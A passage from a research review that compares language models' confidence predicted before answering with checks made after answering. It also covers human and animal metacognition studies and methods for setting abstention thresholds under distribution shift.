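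Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after finishing the task than after the first step: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked. Barkan and colleagues had expected models that reason at length to do better, but they did about as well as the others or worse.

The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and their AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Early in a task, their confidence climbed faster when they were going to succeed than when they were going to fail, which separated successes from failures. But confidence kept climbing on the failures and eventually closed much of the gap. AUROC recovered for several Sonnet models when they were asked to reflect on the solution they had submitted. Before that point, their confidence would have given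 an operator a better signal early in the task than near its end.

### Sound decisions from inflated estimates

Barkan and colleagues also tested how models use their predictions. They offered each model a series of contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing, so c = 1 and the ideal threshold is 50%. The model had to state its chance of success and accept or decline before writing any code.

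The researchers ran 512 series of nine contracts each, and the model could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. They chose tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of facing one it could solve. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, as would one that declined them all, and a perfect predictor would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

Every model remained overconfident, even after seeing its own failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at distinguishing tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. It already had some ability to do this, and began to profit from it once it stopped accepting nearly every task.

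Barkan and colleagues then examined whether the models' decisions fitted their stated estimates. For each model and each running total of money, they found the threshold estimate that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. Nearly all decisions were consistent with these thresholds, which were usually above 50%, as expected from a risk-averse decision-maker. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made approximately rational decisions based on faulty estimates.

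One of the tests behind this evidence could not have failed. The researchers calculated from the thresholds how much each model seemed to value money and confirmed that more money was always worth more, but their formula gives that result for any thresholds between 0 and 100%. The consistency of the thresholds is a real finding, though each model wrote its percentage and then its decision in a single reply, which may have encouraged the two to match. A model's decision adds little to its stated percentage, so an operator can ignore the decision and apply a stricter threshold to the percentage.

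### Trivia and terminal tasks

Results on trivia depend on the model. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), chatbots predicted how many questions in a quiz they would get right, and afterwards estimated how many they had got right. They made the prediction after a few practice questions, before seeing the rest of the quiz. A predicted total can't help a system choose which questions to decline, and the experiment compares only calibration. There were two quizzes, one with 22 questions about popular culture and one with 30 about life at an unnamed university. The table gives the average error, in number of questions, over 100 runs.

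| Chatbot | Culture, before | Culture, after | University, before | University, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.39 | 3.42 | 6.39 | 6.62 |
| Gemini Flash (1.5, then 2.0) | 4.94 | 6.65 | 1.57 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5, then 3.7) | 2.15 | 1.44 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.50 | 2.07 | 3.98 | 3.64 |

The error shrank in three of the eight comparisons, grew in four, and did not change significantly in one. Haiku was the only chatbot that improved on both quizzes. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed more severely in a drawing game. It recognised fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, but predicted 10 correct guesses beforehand and estimated afterwards that it had made 14. Cash and colleagues suggest that chatbots lack the experience of struggling with a question, which people can use as a cue, but they did not test this.

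Models also overestimate their chance of success on terminal tasks, in which an agent sets up software or processes data by typing commands. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compares two small models with GLM-5.2, a leading open model. Each model read only the task description and estimated its chance of success five times, and the researchers averaged the estimates. Each model also attempted each task up to 32 times, so the researchers could compare the average estimate with a success rate instead of a single outcome. The table covers a set of 100 tasks. Its last column gives the Brier score of a forecaster who predicts the model's average success rate for every task.

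| Model | Success rate | Overconfidence | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Lower Brier scores are better, so none of the models beat the constant forecast. On a harder set of 89 tasks, all three gave lower estimates, but their success rates fell further, and overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 points. An estimate can also reflect very little of a model's own ability. On one of the 89 tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded on 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B on none.

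Suvarna and colleagues measured checking differently, by asking each model to pick the best of 32 finished attempts, so their figures for the two methods aren't comparable. On one task, though, the prediction was more accurate. Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and solved the task once in 32 attempts, but when it reviewed the logs of those attempts, it scored 31 of them as successes. Its reviews were more useful on average. On the easier set, the attempt it picked succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 42% for a random choice.

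### Which explanations have been tested

A model working on a mathematics problem may reach an impossible value or find that two methods disagree, which is evidence that its answer is wrong. Kale proposes this kind of explanation for the gain on mathematics, where answers need more reasoning than factual recall does. The probe results give it some support, because activations after an answer predicted correctness better than those before it. However, this difference was smallest on mathematics, where the open models' stated confidence improved by only 0.02 to 0.04. The evidence for a large effect on mathematics therefore comes mainly from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Kale did not test why that model gained so much.

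For patches, Kaddour and colleagues propose anchoring as the explanation. A reviewer who sees tidy, plausible code may stay too close to that first impression and stop accounting for how hard the task was. For example, before seeing any code for a task to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser, the reviewer gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the setting's exact internal name would be hard to know without outside documentation. After seeing a patch that looked complete, the reviewer found the logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

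Anchoring is consistent with that example, but nobody has tested it directly on patches. The indirect evidence from the bug-finding prompt is mixed. With that prompt, Claude's AUROC rose back to 0.64, as expected under anchoring, but GPT's fell from 0.58 to 0.55. A direct test could vary how polished a patch looks without changing whether it works, and measure how much confidence changes.

Kaddour and colleagues tested another explanation for the overconfidence, that models favour their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and those patches did succeed more often over the full set of tasks. Both were also overconfident about the other model's patches, so self-preference can't be the main cause.

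Self-preference may matter more when the prompt tells a model that an answer is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were generally more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. The gap was widest for one group of wrong answers, where confidence was close to 0% when the answers were presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own. The patch reviewers were assessing another agent's patch, so this effect is unlikely to explain their overconfidence. But Kale's second prompt began by telling the model that it had already answered the problem, which may have inflated its confidence after answering.

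Differences in wording complicate every such comparison, because the prompts before and after an answer cannot be identical. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) measured confidence by the probability a model gives to an answer's tokens, and placed the same answers in different prompts. The average AUROC was 0.775 in the prompt that had produced the answer, 0.730 after the label "Guess:" in another prompt, and 0.573 in a bare context. This 0.20 range exceeds every before-and-after difference in Kale's table except Claude's on mathematics. Stated percentages may be less sensitive to wording than token probabilities, but small differences in AUROC between a prediction and a check are weak evidence unless they persist across several wordings.

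Coding agents' activations may also contain more information about correctness than the agents' stated estimates. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that probes on these activations identified fully correct programs with an AUROC of up to 0.83 and predicted the results of future edits better than chance up to 25 steps ahead. The study did not use the same models and tasks as Kaddour and colleagues, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a check based on activations might succeed on patches where asking the model fails.

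## How people judge their answers before and after giving them

People also abstain in two ways. Someone asked for a stranger's phone number replies "I don't know" at once, without searching their memory. A witness in court may think of a name, doubt it, and reply "I don't remember". Psychologists have measured how accurate such judgments are since the 1960s, and they distinguish three kinds, which Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, define roughly as follows:

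- A judgment of learning is a prediction that one will later recall something one has just studied.
- A feeling of knowing is a prediction, usually after a failed attempt to recall an answer, that one would recognise it.
- Retrospective confidence is a judgment that an answer one has already given is right.

Only retrospective confidence corresponds to a post-generation check. Some work on language models uses "judgment of learning" for the confidence a model states after answering, but in psychology the term means a prediction. The feeling of knowing is closer to pre-generation prediction, but the match is only approximate, because a person who has just failed to recall an answer already has some evidence that the question is hard for them.

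### The feeling of knowing

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether people's feeling of knowing an answer they can't recall is accurate. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe the procedure. People first tried to answer questions such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they missed, they predicted whether they would recognise the right answer. They then took a multiple-choice test on the same questions to check these predictions. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the predictions were fairly accurate. Dozens of later studies used the same method or a variant.

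Nelson and Narens later divided the subject into monitoring, which is assessing one's own knowledge, and control, which is acting on that assessment, for example by giving up a search or withholding an answer. A person can be good at one and bad at the other. In a system that abstains, computing a confidence score is monitoring, and using a threshold to decide whether to answer is control.

It is unclear from Hart's result how people can tell that their memory contains an answer they can't retrieve. Koriat (1993) argued that they infer it from whatever comes to mind while they search, and have no direct access to the stored memory. The more they can recall that seems relevant, the stronger the feeling, whether or not the material is correct. On this account, the feeling is usually accurate because people who have learned an answer can usually recall something about it. Koriat (1995) lists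 other clues that people may use, such as how much they know about the topic, or a memory of having met the person whose name they have forgotten.

### Deciding before searching

Lynne Reder, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how people decide whether they know an answer before they try to recall it. Her experiments work like a game show in which contestants press a buzzer as soon as they think they know the answer. In 1987 she reported that people could decide whether they were likely to know the answer to a general-knowledge question considerably faster than they could start saying it, so they probably made this judgment before retrieving the answer. According to Carnegie Mellon's summary of this work, the accepted view until then was that people search their memory first and turn to calculation or inference only if the search fails.

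Reder and Frank Ritter then examined what the quick decision depends on. Participants saw arithmetic problems, some repeatedly, and had to choose at once between recalling the answer and working it out. Their choice depended on how familiar the terms of the problem were, not on whether they knew the answer. Someone who has often seen 18 × 27, for example, might expect to recall the answer to 18 + 27 as well.

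Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, cite further experiments in which showing people parts of a question in advance strengthened their feeling of knowing without improving their recall. Familiarity with a question can therefore distort people's judgment before they answer. The ease with which an answer comes to mind can also distort retrospective confidence, the judgment they make afterward. When people were shown possible answers in advance, those answers later came to mind more easily, and people were more confident in them whether they were right or wrong.

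The two explanations of the feeling of knowing are compatible. People could use familiarity to decide quickly whether searching their memory is worthwhile, and the results of the search could then influence any later judgment.

### Three direct comparisons

Few studies have measured both predictions and retrospective confidence on the same task. Three that did found retrospective confidence more accurate, but they differ in what people had seen when they made their predictions.

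Siedlecka and colleagues gave 97 volunteers 20 seconds to work on each anagram. A word then appeared for about a third of a second, and the volunteers decided whether it was the solution. Half of the words were solutions, and the others differed from the solution by one or two letters, as TOASTER differs from SENATOR. One group rated its confidence after responding, a second after seeing the word but before responding, and a third before seeing the word. The scale had four steps, from guessing to very confident.

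The researchers fitted a regression to the results of the 86 volunteers who had clearly done better than chance and had varied their ratings. In the group that rated after responding, each step up the scale raised the odds of a correct response (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 88%. The increase was 49% in the group that had seen the word but not yet responded, and 34% in the group that had not seen the word. The difference between 88% and 49% is only just significant, and only in a one-sided test. The two groups that rated before responding did not differ reliably from each other.

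The second group had all the information the task would provide but had not yet responded. Siedlecka and colleagues suggest that responding adds evidence, because people keep processing the problem while they respond and sometimes notice a mistake. However, people in the second group may have silently chosen an answer before giving their rating, which would make the rating partly retrospective.

The difference was much larger in *Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016). Participants saw two circles of dots and chose the one with more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty until each person was right about 71% of the time, then kept it constant for 200 trials. Participants stated their confidence after every trial. Before every fifth trial, they also predicted their chance of success without seeing the dots. A payment rule rewarded honest reports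 of both. The predictions had an AUROC indistinguishable from 0.5, and confidence after the choice ranked the trials significantly better.

This result doesn't show that people predict badly, because every trial was equally hard and the dots were still hidden. The best prediction was therefore the same number each time, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Participants fell slightly short of this ideal because their predictions drifted with how confident they had felt on the last few trials. Seeing the dots helped them rank their choices, but they were overconfident both before and after choosing. Those who overestimated themselves most in one judgment tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.43).

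The most recent comparison is in Otomo and Kawachi (2026), *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*. They briefly showed 26 people six striped patches and asked whether one had a stronger contrast than the rest. Participants rated their confidence before or after answering, either for a single trial (a local judgment) or for five trials together (a global one). The predictions again came before the patches appeared. For single trials, a rise of one standard deviation in a person's confidence went with 82% higher odds of being right when the rating came afterwards, and 7.5% higher odds when it came beforehand, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. For sets of five trials, the figures were 28% afterwards and 3.5% beforehand.

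In all four conditions, though, people with higher average confidence also got more trials right. So their predictions contained some information about who would do well, but little or none about which trials a given person would get wrong. Only information about particular trials helps someone decide when to abstain. A study that pools answers from many people or models can mix the two kinds of information and make predictions look more useful for abstention than they are.

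The table shows what the judges in each study had seen. The increases in odds can't be compared between studies because one is per step of a scale and the other is per standard deviation.

| Study | When they judged | What they had seen | Link with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siedlecka and colleagues | before the word | the anagram | odds +34% |
| Siedlecka and colleagues | before responding | the anagram and the word | odds +49% |
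| Siedlecka and colleagues | after responding | all of it, and their response | odds +88% |
| Fleming and colleagues | before the dots | earlier trials only | AUROC about 0.5 |
| Fleming and colleagues | after choosing | the dots and their choice | higher AUROC |
| Otomo and Kawachi, single trials | before the patches | earlier trials only | odds +7.5%, not significant |
| Otomo and Kawachi, single trials | after responding | the patches and their response | odds +82% |

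Participants in the two perception studies predicted their success before seeing the question, whereas a language model has read the question when it predicts its own. The large differences in those studies are therefore a poor guide to how much a model gains by answering first. Siedlecka's second group is the closest match to the model's situation, and its disadvantage from judging before answering was smaller and less certain.

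Evidence from brain injuries suggests that people's feeling of knowing before they answer and their retrospective confidence afterwards depend partly on different processes. Fleming and colleagues cite one study in which damage to the right ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobe, made the feeling of knowing less accurate but did not affect retrospective confidence. In another, patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobe had less accurate retrospective confidence, but their feeling of knowing was unaffected.

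### Withholding an answer that has come to mind

Koriat and Goldsmith studied the closest human equivalent of selective answering. In their model, a person retrieves the best answer they can, estimates the probability that it is right, and gives it only if that probability reaches a threshold set by the payoffs, as in Chow's rule.

Researchers measure the answers people give by accuracy and quantity. Accuracy is the share of given answers that are right, or 1 minus the risk. Quantity is the share of all questions answered correctly, or coverage times accuracy. A witness who correctly names three of the five people present, and no one else, has an accuracy of 100% and a quantity of 60%. Adding the name of someone who wasn't there lowers the accuracy to 75% and leaves the quantity unchanged.

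Their simulations show how the two measures trade off. Suppose a person's estimates are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a threshold t, the person answers a share 1 − t of the questions, and the average chance of being right on those is halfway between t and 1:

accuracy = (1 + t) / 2

quantity = (1 − t) × (1 + t) / 2 = (1 − t²) / 2

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 increases accuracy from 50% to 75% and reduces quantity from 50% to 37.5%. Raising it further to 0.9 increases accuracy by another 20 points but reduces quantity by 28. Each point of accuracy gained therefore takes away more quantity as the threshold rises. The trade-off disappears only if the person can tell right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

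In the first experiment, 71 students answered 60 general-knowledge questions. About half answered from memory, and the rest chose among five options. They first had to answer every question and state their confidence, then took the test again and could leave questions blank. A right answer earned one shekel, and a wrong one cost one shekel for some students and ten for the others. Under Chow's rule, the ideal confidence thresholds for answering are 1/2 = 0.50 and 10/11 = 0.91. The thresholds that best fitted the students' choices averaged 0.61 and 0.84. Students facing the larger penalty thus set a higher threshold, but the difference was smaller than ideal, perhaps because nobody had to pay a net loss.

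A single confidence threshold for each student accounted for 92% of the decisions to answer or leave a question blank. Confidence predicted these decisions better than it predicted whether the answers were right. Among students who answered from memory, confidence had a correlation of 0.97 with the decision and 0.87 with correctness, where 1 is perfect. Koriat and Goldsmith conclude that people rely on their confidence more than its accuracy justifies, presumably because they have no better guide.

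The second experiment tested what happens when confidence is misleading. Thirty students all answered a mix of ordinary and deceptive questions from memory, with a penalty of one shekel. For example, many people asked for the capital of Australia confidently answer Sydney instead of Canberra. The table gives the results of both experiments for answers from memory.

| Questions | Right when they had to answer | Accuracy when free to withhold | Quantity when free to withhold |
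|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, penalty 1 | 46.7% (both groups) | 76.4% | 38.0% |
| First experiment, penalty 10 | 46.7% (both groups) | 88.1% | 38.5% |
| Second experiment, ordinary | 27.9% | 75.0% | 22.3% |
| Second experiment, deceptive | 11.8% | 21.0% | 7.6% |

With the lower penalty in the first experiment, the freedom to withhold answers raised accuracy by 64% in relative terms but reduced the number of right answers by 19%, a loss that would be called over-abstention in a model. Quantity was lower still with the higher penalty, at 39.1% compared with 44.6%, after adjusting for how much the students knew and averaging over both kinds of test. The unadjusted results don't show this further loss because the students who faced the higher penalty happened to know more.

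Withholding answers hardly helped on the deceptive questions. The students needed 50% accuracy to break even and reached 21%. Their thresholds were about the same for deceptive questions (0.63) and ordinary ones (0.68), so the problem was in their monitoring rather than their control. The difficulty of the questions doesn't explain the result either. When the researchers combined ordinary and very hard questions into a set on which students got only 11.2% right, letting them withhold answers raised accuracy to 63.0%.

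The deceptive questions resemble the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues studied in language models. Koriat and Goldsmith chose these questions using Koriat's 1995 study, which had found that when people failed to recall the answer to such a question, their feeling of knowing was unrelated, or even negatively related, to whether they later recognised it. A question that brings plausible but wrong material to mind can therefore mislead people both before and after they have an answer.

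People can also give a less detailed answer instead of abstaining. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the model to cover this choice. A person who is unsure whether a battle took place in 1743 can say it was in the eighteenth century, which is less informative but more likely to be right.

### Monkeys that decline a test

Animals can't report their confidence in words, so researchers let them act on it. Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and tested, after a delay, whether they could pick it out from several. On some trials, the monkeys could decline the test in exchange for a less attractive reward. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox, the monkeys remembered less and declined more tests after longer delays, but even then they did well on the tests they chose to take.

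Hampton's monkeys had to choose whether to take a test before it appeared. In a later experiment, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed six monkeys five pictures in a row and then asked which of two had come first. A right answer earned two food pellets, a wrong one earned nothing and a pause, and declining earned one pellet. A monkey that guessed would be right half the time and also average one pellet, so its only reason to decline was to avoid the pause. The monkeys still declined more often when the test was harder because the two pictures had been close together in the list, and they were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take.

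In that experiment, the monkeys could see the two pictures when they chose whether to take the test, so they might have learned to decline tests that looked a certain way. Monkeys can't do this if they have to choose before the test appears. Brown, in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, found that they still declined harder tests more often under that condition.

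Monkeys can also judge an answer after giving it. In an experiment by Nate Kornell and colleagues, monkeys picked a picture and then chose between two symbols. Choosing the risky symbol earned a large reward if they had picked the right picture and nothing if they hadn't, while the other symbol always earned a small reward. They chose the risky symbol more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

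*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their own mental processes. Researchers still disagree about whether a monkey that declines a test knows that it is uncertain or merely reacts to being uncertain. The difference matters little for abstention, since either would lead the monkey to decline the right tests.

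These results also qualify the perception studies, where predictions barely worked. Hampton's monkeys had already seen the picture they had to remember, and their success on the test would depend on how strong that memory was. A prediction made before there is an answer can be accurate if the judge already has the information that success depends on.

### What carries over to language models

People use early judgments mainly to decide whether to search their memory, and later ones to decide whether to report an answer. Koriat, Goldsmith and Halamish (2008), in *Controlled Processes in Voluntary Remembering*, treat the decision whether to search memory separately from the processes that follow retrieval. Starting a hopeless search wastes a few seconds, whereas reporting a wrong answer can mislead a listener. An early judgment can therefore be rough, as long as it is quick and does not rule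 out too many questions the person could answer.

Similar considerations apply to language models, because drafting an answer takes computation and a wrong answer can harm the user. This is a reason to consider the same division of labour for models, even if they judge their answers in a completely different way from people.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, find similarities between people and language models, such as a tendency to be overconfident. Koriat has proposed that people feel certain when the candidate answers that come to mind agree, which resembles measuring a model's confidence by how much its sampled answers agree. But Steyvers and Peters point out that human confidence is thought to depend on a separate evaluation of the mental states that produced an answer, and that a language model may not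 make such an evaluation unless prompted to.

People and models also have different clues to whether an answer is right. In the experiment with dots, people were more confident after quick choices than after slow ones. When a model rereads its own draft, the text contains no record of hesitation. Token probabilities may be the nearest equivalent. Steyvers and Peters report that confidence derived from these probabilities tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence a model states in words.

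## What happens to each signal when the questions or the model change

Operators usually set a threshold using one collection of questions and one version of a model, then apply it to others. The threshold can become wrong if users ask about new topics, if the share of hard questions rises while the topics stay the same, or if the developer updates the model. Any of these changes can make the score worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. They can also leave the ranking intact but change how often an answer with a given score is right, which is much easier to repair.

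### More hard questions

The table gives the results per 100 questions for the check that accepts 80% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones, if harder questions lower the model's accuracy from 60% to 30%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts accepted | 48 | 24 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 8 | 14 |
| Coverage | 56% | 38% |
| Accuracy of released answers | 85.7% | 63.2% |
| Score with a penalty of c = 3 | +24 | −18 |

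The check is unchanged, with an AUROC of 0.80 in both columns, but a draft it accepts is now much less likely to be right. The check accepts 80% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones, so by Bayes' rule, acceptance multiplies the odds that a draft is right by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Those odds used to rise from 1.5 to 6 (a probability of 86%), and now they rise from 0.43 to 1.7 (63%).

The operator can notice this without marking any answers. If the model's accuracy is p, the check accepts 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) of drafts, so a fall in coverage from 56% to 38% implies that p has fallen to 0.3. That inference assumes the check still accepts 80% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones, which is optimistic if wrong answers to hard questions are also harder to recognise.

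An ideal pre-generation prediction would do better. Suppose the model gets 80% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right, and the share of easy questions falls from two-thirds to one-sixth, so that overall accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, as before. A prediction of 80% for each easy question and 20% for each hard one stays calibrated. With a threshold of 75%, the system answers only the easy questions. Its coverage drops from 67% to 17%, but 80% of its answers are still right, and it scores +3 instead of −18. Real predictions are far from ideal, and no experiment seems to have varied only the share of hard questions and compared both signals.

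If a check never accepts a wrong draft, this change doesn't affect the accuracy of released answers, because every draft it accepts is right at any p. Exact lookups and complete tests come close to this standard. If a check accepts 80% of right drafts and 1% of wrong ones, the accuracy of released answers falls only from 99.2% to 97.2%.

### What a risk guarantee covers

Some methods choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee on risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave one for image classifiers. The operator sets a risk limit and an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails, and supplies marked examples. The algorithm sorts these by confidence and searches for the lowest threshold it can certify. At each candidate threshold, it counts the n examples above the threshold and the k errors among them, then solves for b in

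Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k. The solution is the highest risk that could plausibly have produced so few errors. For example, no errors in 100 answers doesn't prove that the risk is zero. With a true risk of 3%, a run of 100 right answers would still happen about 5% of the time, so the 95% bound is about 3%. The algorithm tries several thresholds, so it divides δ among them.

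With δ at 0.1%, this method guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% on ImageNet, a large image collection, while labelling almost 60% of the photographs. A label counted as right if it was among the classifier's top five guesses.

The proof assumes that the marked examples and the later ones are independent draws from the same source. If the questions get harder, the guarantee still holds for the old questions but may not hold for the new ones. In the example above, the risk rises from 14% to 37% at the same threshold.

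Conformal risk control is a newer family of methods with the same aim. It relies on a slightly weaker assumption, exchangeability, which means that mixing the calibration questions with the new ones and shuffling them would make no statistical difference. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) shows that after a shift, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer can rise by at most the statistical distance between the old and new questions. This bound is valid but often too loose to use. In the example, the share rises from 8% to 14%, while the bound allows 58%.

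### What recalibration can repair

If only the mix of questions has changed, the operator can reweight the old marked examples. Suppose easy questions have fallen from two-thirds of the mix to one-sixth, and hard ones have risen from one-third to five-sixths. Each easy example then gets a weight of 0.25, and each hard one gets 2.5. If the calibration set had 200 easy and 100 hard questions, and the check accepted 128 right and 8 wrong drafts on the easy ones and 16 right and 16 wrong on the hard ones, the weighted totals are 72 right and 42 wrong. This gives the correct new accuracy for accepted drafts, 63.2%, without marking any new answers.

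Reweighting assumes that the model is as likely as before to get any particular question right. An update to the model breaks this assumption. Reweighting also can't help with a topic that is missing from the calibration set, since there are no questions on that topic to give more weight to.

The weights are also hard to learn. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study an operator who needs to guarantee both a maximum risk and a minimum coverage. They prove that if the operator knows only a limit on the size of the weights, no procedure can certify both for every possible shift, however much data there is. Certification becomes possible if the operator defines groups of questions in advance and only the sizes of the groups change. In 1,024 simulated cases, their method certified 583 with the exact weights but only 8 with estimated weights, and none of these certificates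 was false. When they moved a question-answering system from Wikipedia passages to news articles, the method certified no threshold.

Refusal is sometimes the only correct result. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower limit on abstention. If a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the operator allows a risk of α, the system must abstain on at least

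(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them, even with a perfect confidence score. With a 10% limit, a fall in accuracy from 60% to 30% raises the minimum from one-third of questions to two-thirds.

Kotte also applied thresholds set on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate was above the limit, and the error rate among released answers still exceeded the limit in 14. Adaptive updating, which moves the threshold after each marked answer, did no better at any of the seven speeds tested. In a test where the questions changed gradually over time, however, it reduced violations from 60% to 4%. The printed rule lowers the threshold after an error, which is the wrong direction, but the good results under gradual change suggest that the experiments used the correct rule. A separate monitor that saw the right answer to every question certified none of the 16 cases, so it gave no false assurance.

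Recalibration takes little computation once new answers have been marked, though marking them is most of the work. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends monitoring the thresholds over a rolling window of recent cases and repeating the search when they drift too far, which requires no training.

### New topics

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, ran the classic experiment on unfamiliar topics, using a version of BERT that picked its answers out of supplied passages. They trained it on SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, and tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. The model correctly answered 81% of the questions from SQuAD, 40 to 48% from four of the other datasets, and 18% from the fifth.

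The simplest score was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. When this was 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions (those from SQuAD) and about 45% on unfamiliar ones. A single threshold therefore withheld too many answers to familiar questions and too few to unfamiliar ones. The score worked well on each kind of question alone but failed when they were mixed, as can happen with any score that is calibrated differently on two kinds of question.

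To address this, they trained a small classifier to predict errors from the model's five highest answer probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained it on SQuAD and a second dataset, and tested it with a third that was not used in training. The table gives the share of questions each method could answer while keeping 80% accuracy.

| Confidence score | Coverage |
|---|---|
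| The model's own probability | 48.2% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect score | 74.9% |

Examples from any unfamiliar dataset helped a little, and they helped most when the dataset resembled the one in the test. The classifier needed information from both before and after the model answered. Coverage fell to 51.7% without the passage length, which is known beforehand, and to 24.6% without the answer probabilities. Abstaining on every unfamiliar question would have worked poorly because the model answered many of them correctly.

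Newer models have the same problem. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence in words. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a model trained on general-knowledge questions ranked answers almost as well as one trained on GSM8K (an AUROC of 0.701 against 0.704), but its ECE was 0.128 instead of 0.075. The model trained on GSM8K did worse on both measures when tested on the general-knowledge questions, with an AUROC of 0.655 instead of 0.738 and an ECE of 0.231 instead of 0.041. Probes and P(IK), which use only the question, also transfer their ranking better than their thresholds.

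A learned correction can even make confidence estimates worse when the questions change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes a correction based on token probabilities that was well calibrated on familiar data. When it was learned on one set of math problems and applied to another, it did worse than the uncorrected probabilities.

### Both signals on the same new topics

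*Beyond Calibration* measured models' stated confidence before and after they answered English trivia, the same trivia translated into Marathi, and 201 questions that native speakers wrote about local events reported in Marathi news. The table gives the results for two commercial models.

| Model and estimate | ECE, English | ECE, translated | ECE, local | AUROC, English | AUROC, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
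| GPT-5.4, before | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.567 | 0.521 |
| GPT-5.4, after | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 | 0.606 | 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 | 0.656 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 | 0.703 | 0.616 |

Translating the questions had little effect, but switching to unfamiliar facts had a large one. On the local questions, calibration worsened about twice as much for the predictions as for the later estimates. The ranking also weakened slightly more for the predictions, although with 201 questions those differences could be due to chance. The local questions differ from the trivia in other ways besides being local, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

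Finlay and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They trained models on math problems to state a confidence that matched the share of their attempts that succeeded. One version stated it before reasoning and another after answering. The table lists each result as before/after, for models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. GPQA has graduate-level science questions. SimpleQA has questions about obscure facts, and the models got only about 5% of these right.

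| Questions | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (as in training) | 0.070 / 0.079 | 0.681 / 0.793 | 0.023 / 0.039 | 0.508 / 0.787 |
| GPQA | 0.387 / 0.218 | 0.553 / 0.622 | 0.190 / 0.090 | 0.571 / 0.733 |
| TriviaQA | 0.130 / 0.121 | 0.606 / 0.840 | 0.183 / 0.183 | 0.495 / 0.868 |
| SimpleQA | 0.661 / 0.464 | 0.557 / 0.657 | 0.756 / 0.492 | 0.487 / 0.683 |

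On math, the early confidence was slightly better calibrated than the later one, but its ECE rose more on every new topic, for both models. The 30-billion-parameter model's early confidence had almost no ranking ability even on math, so changing the topic could not reduce that ability much. Both signals were unreliable on SimpleQA, where even the later confidence was far too high.

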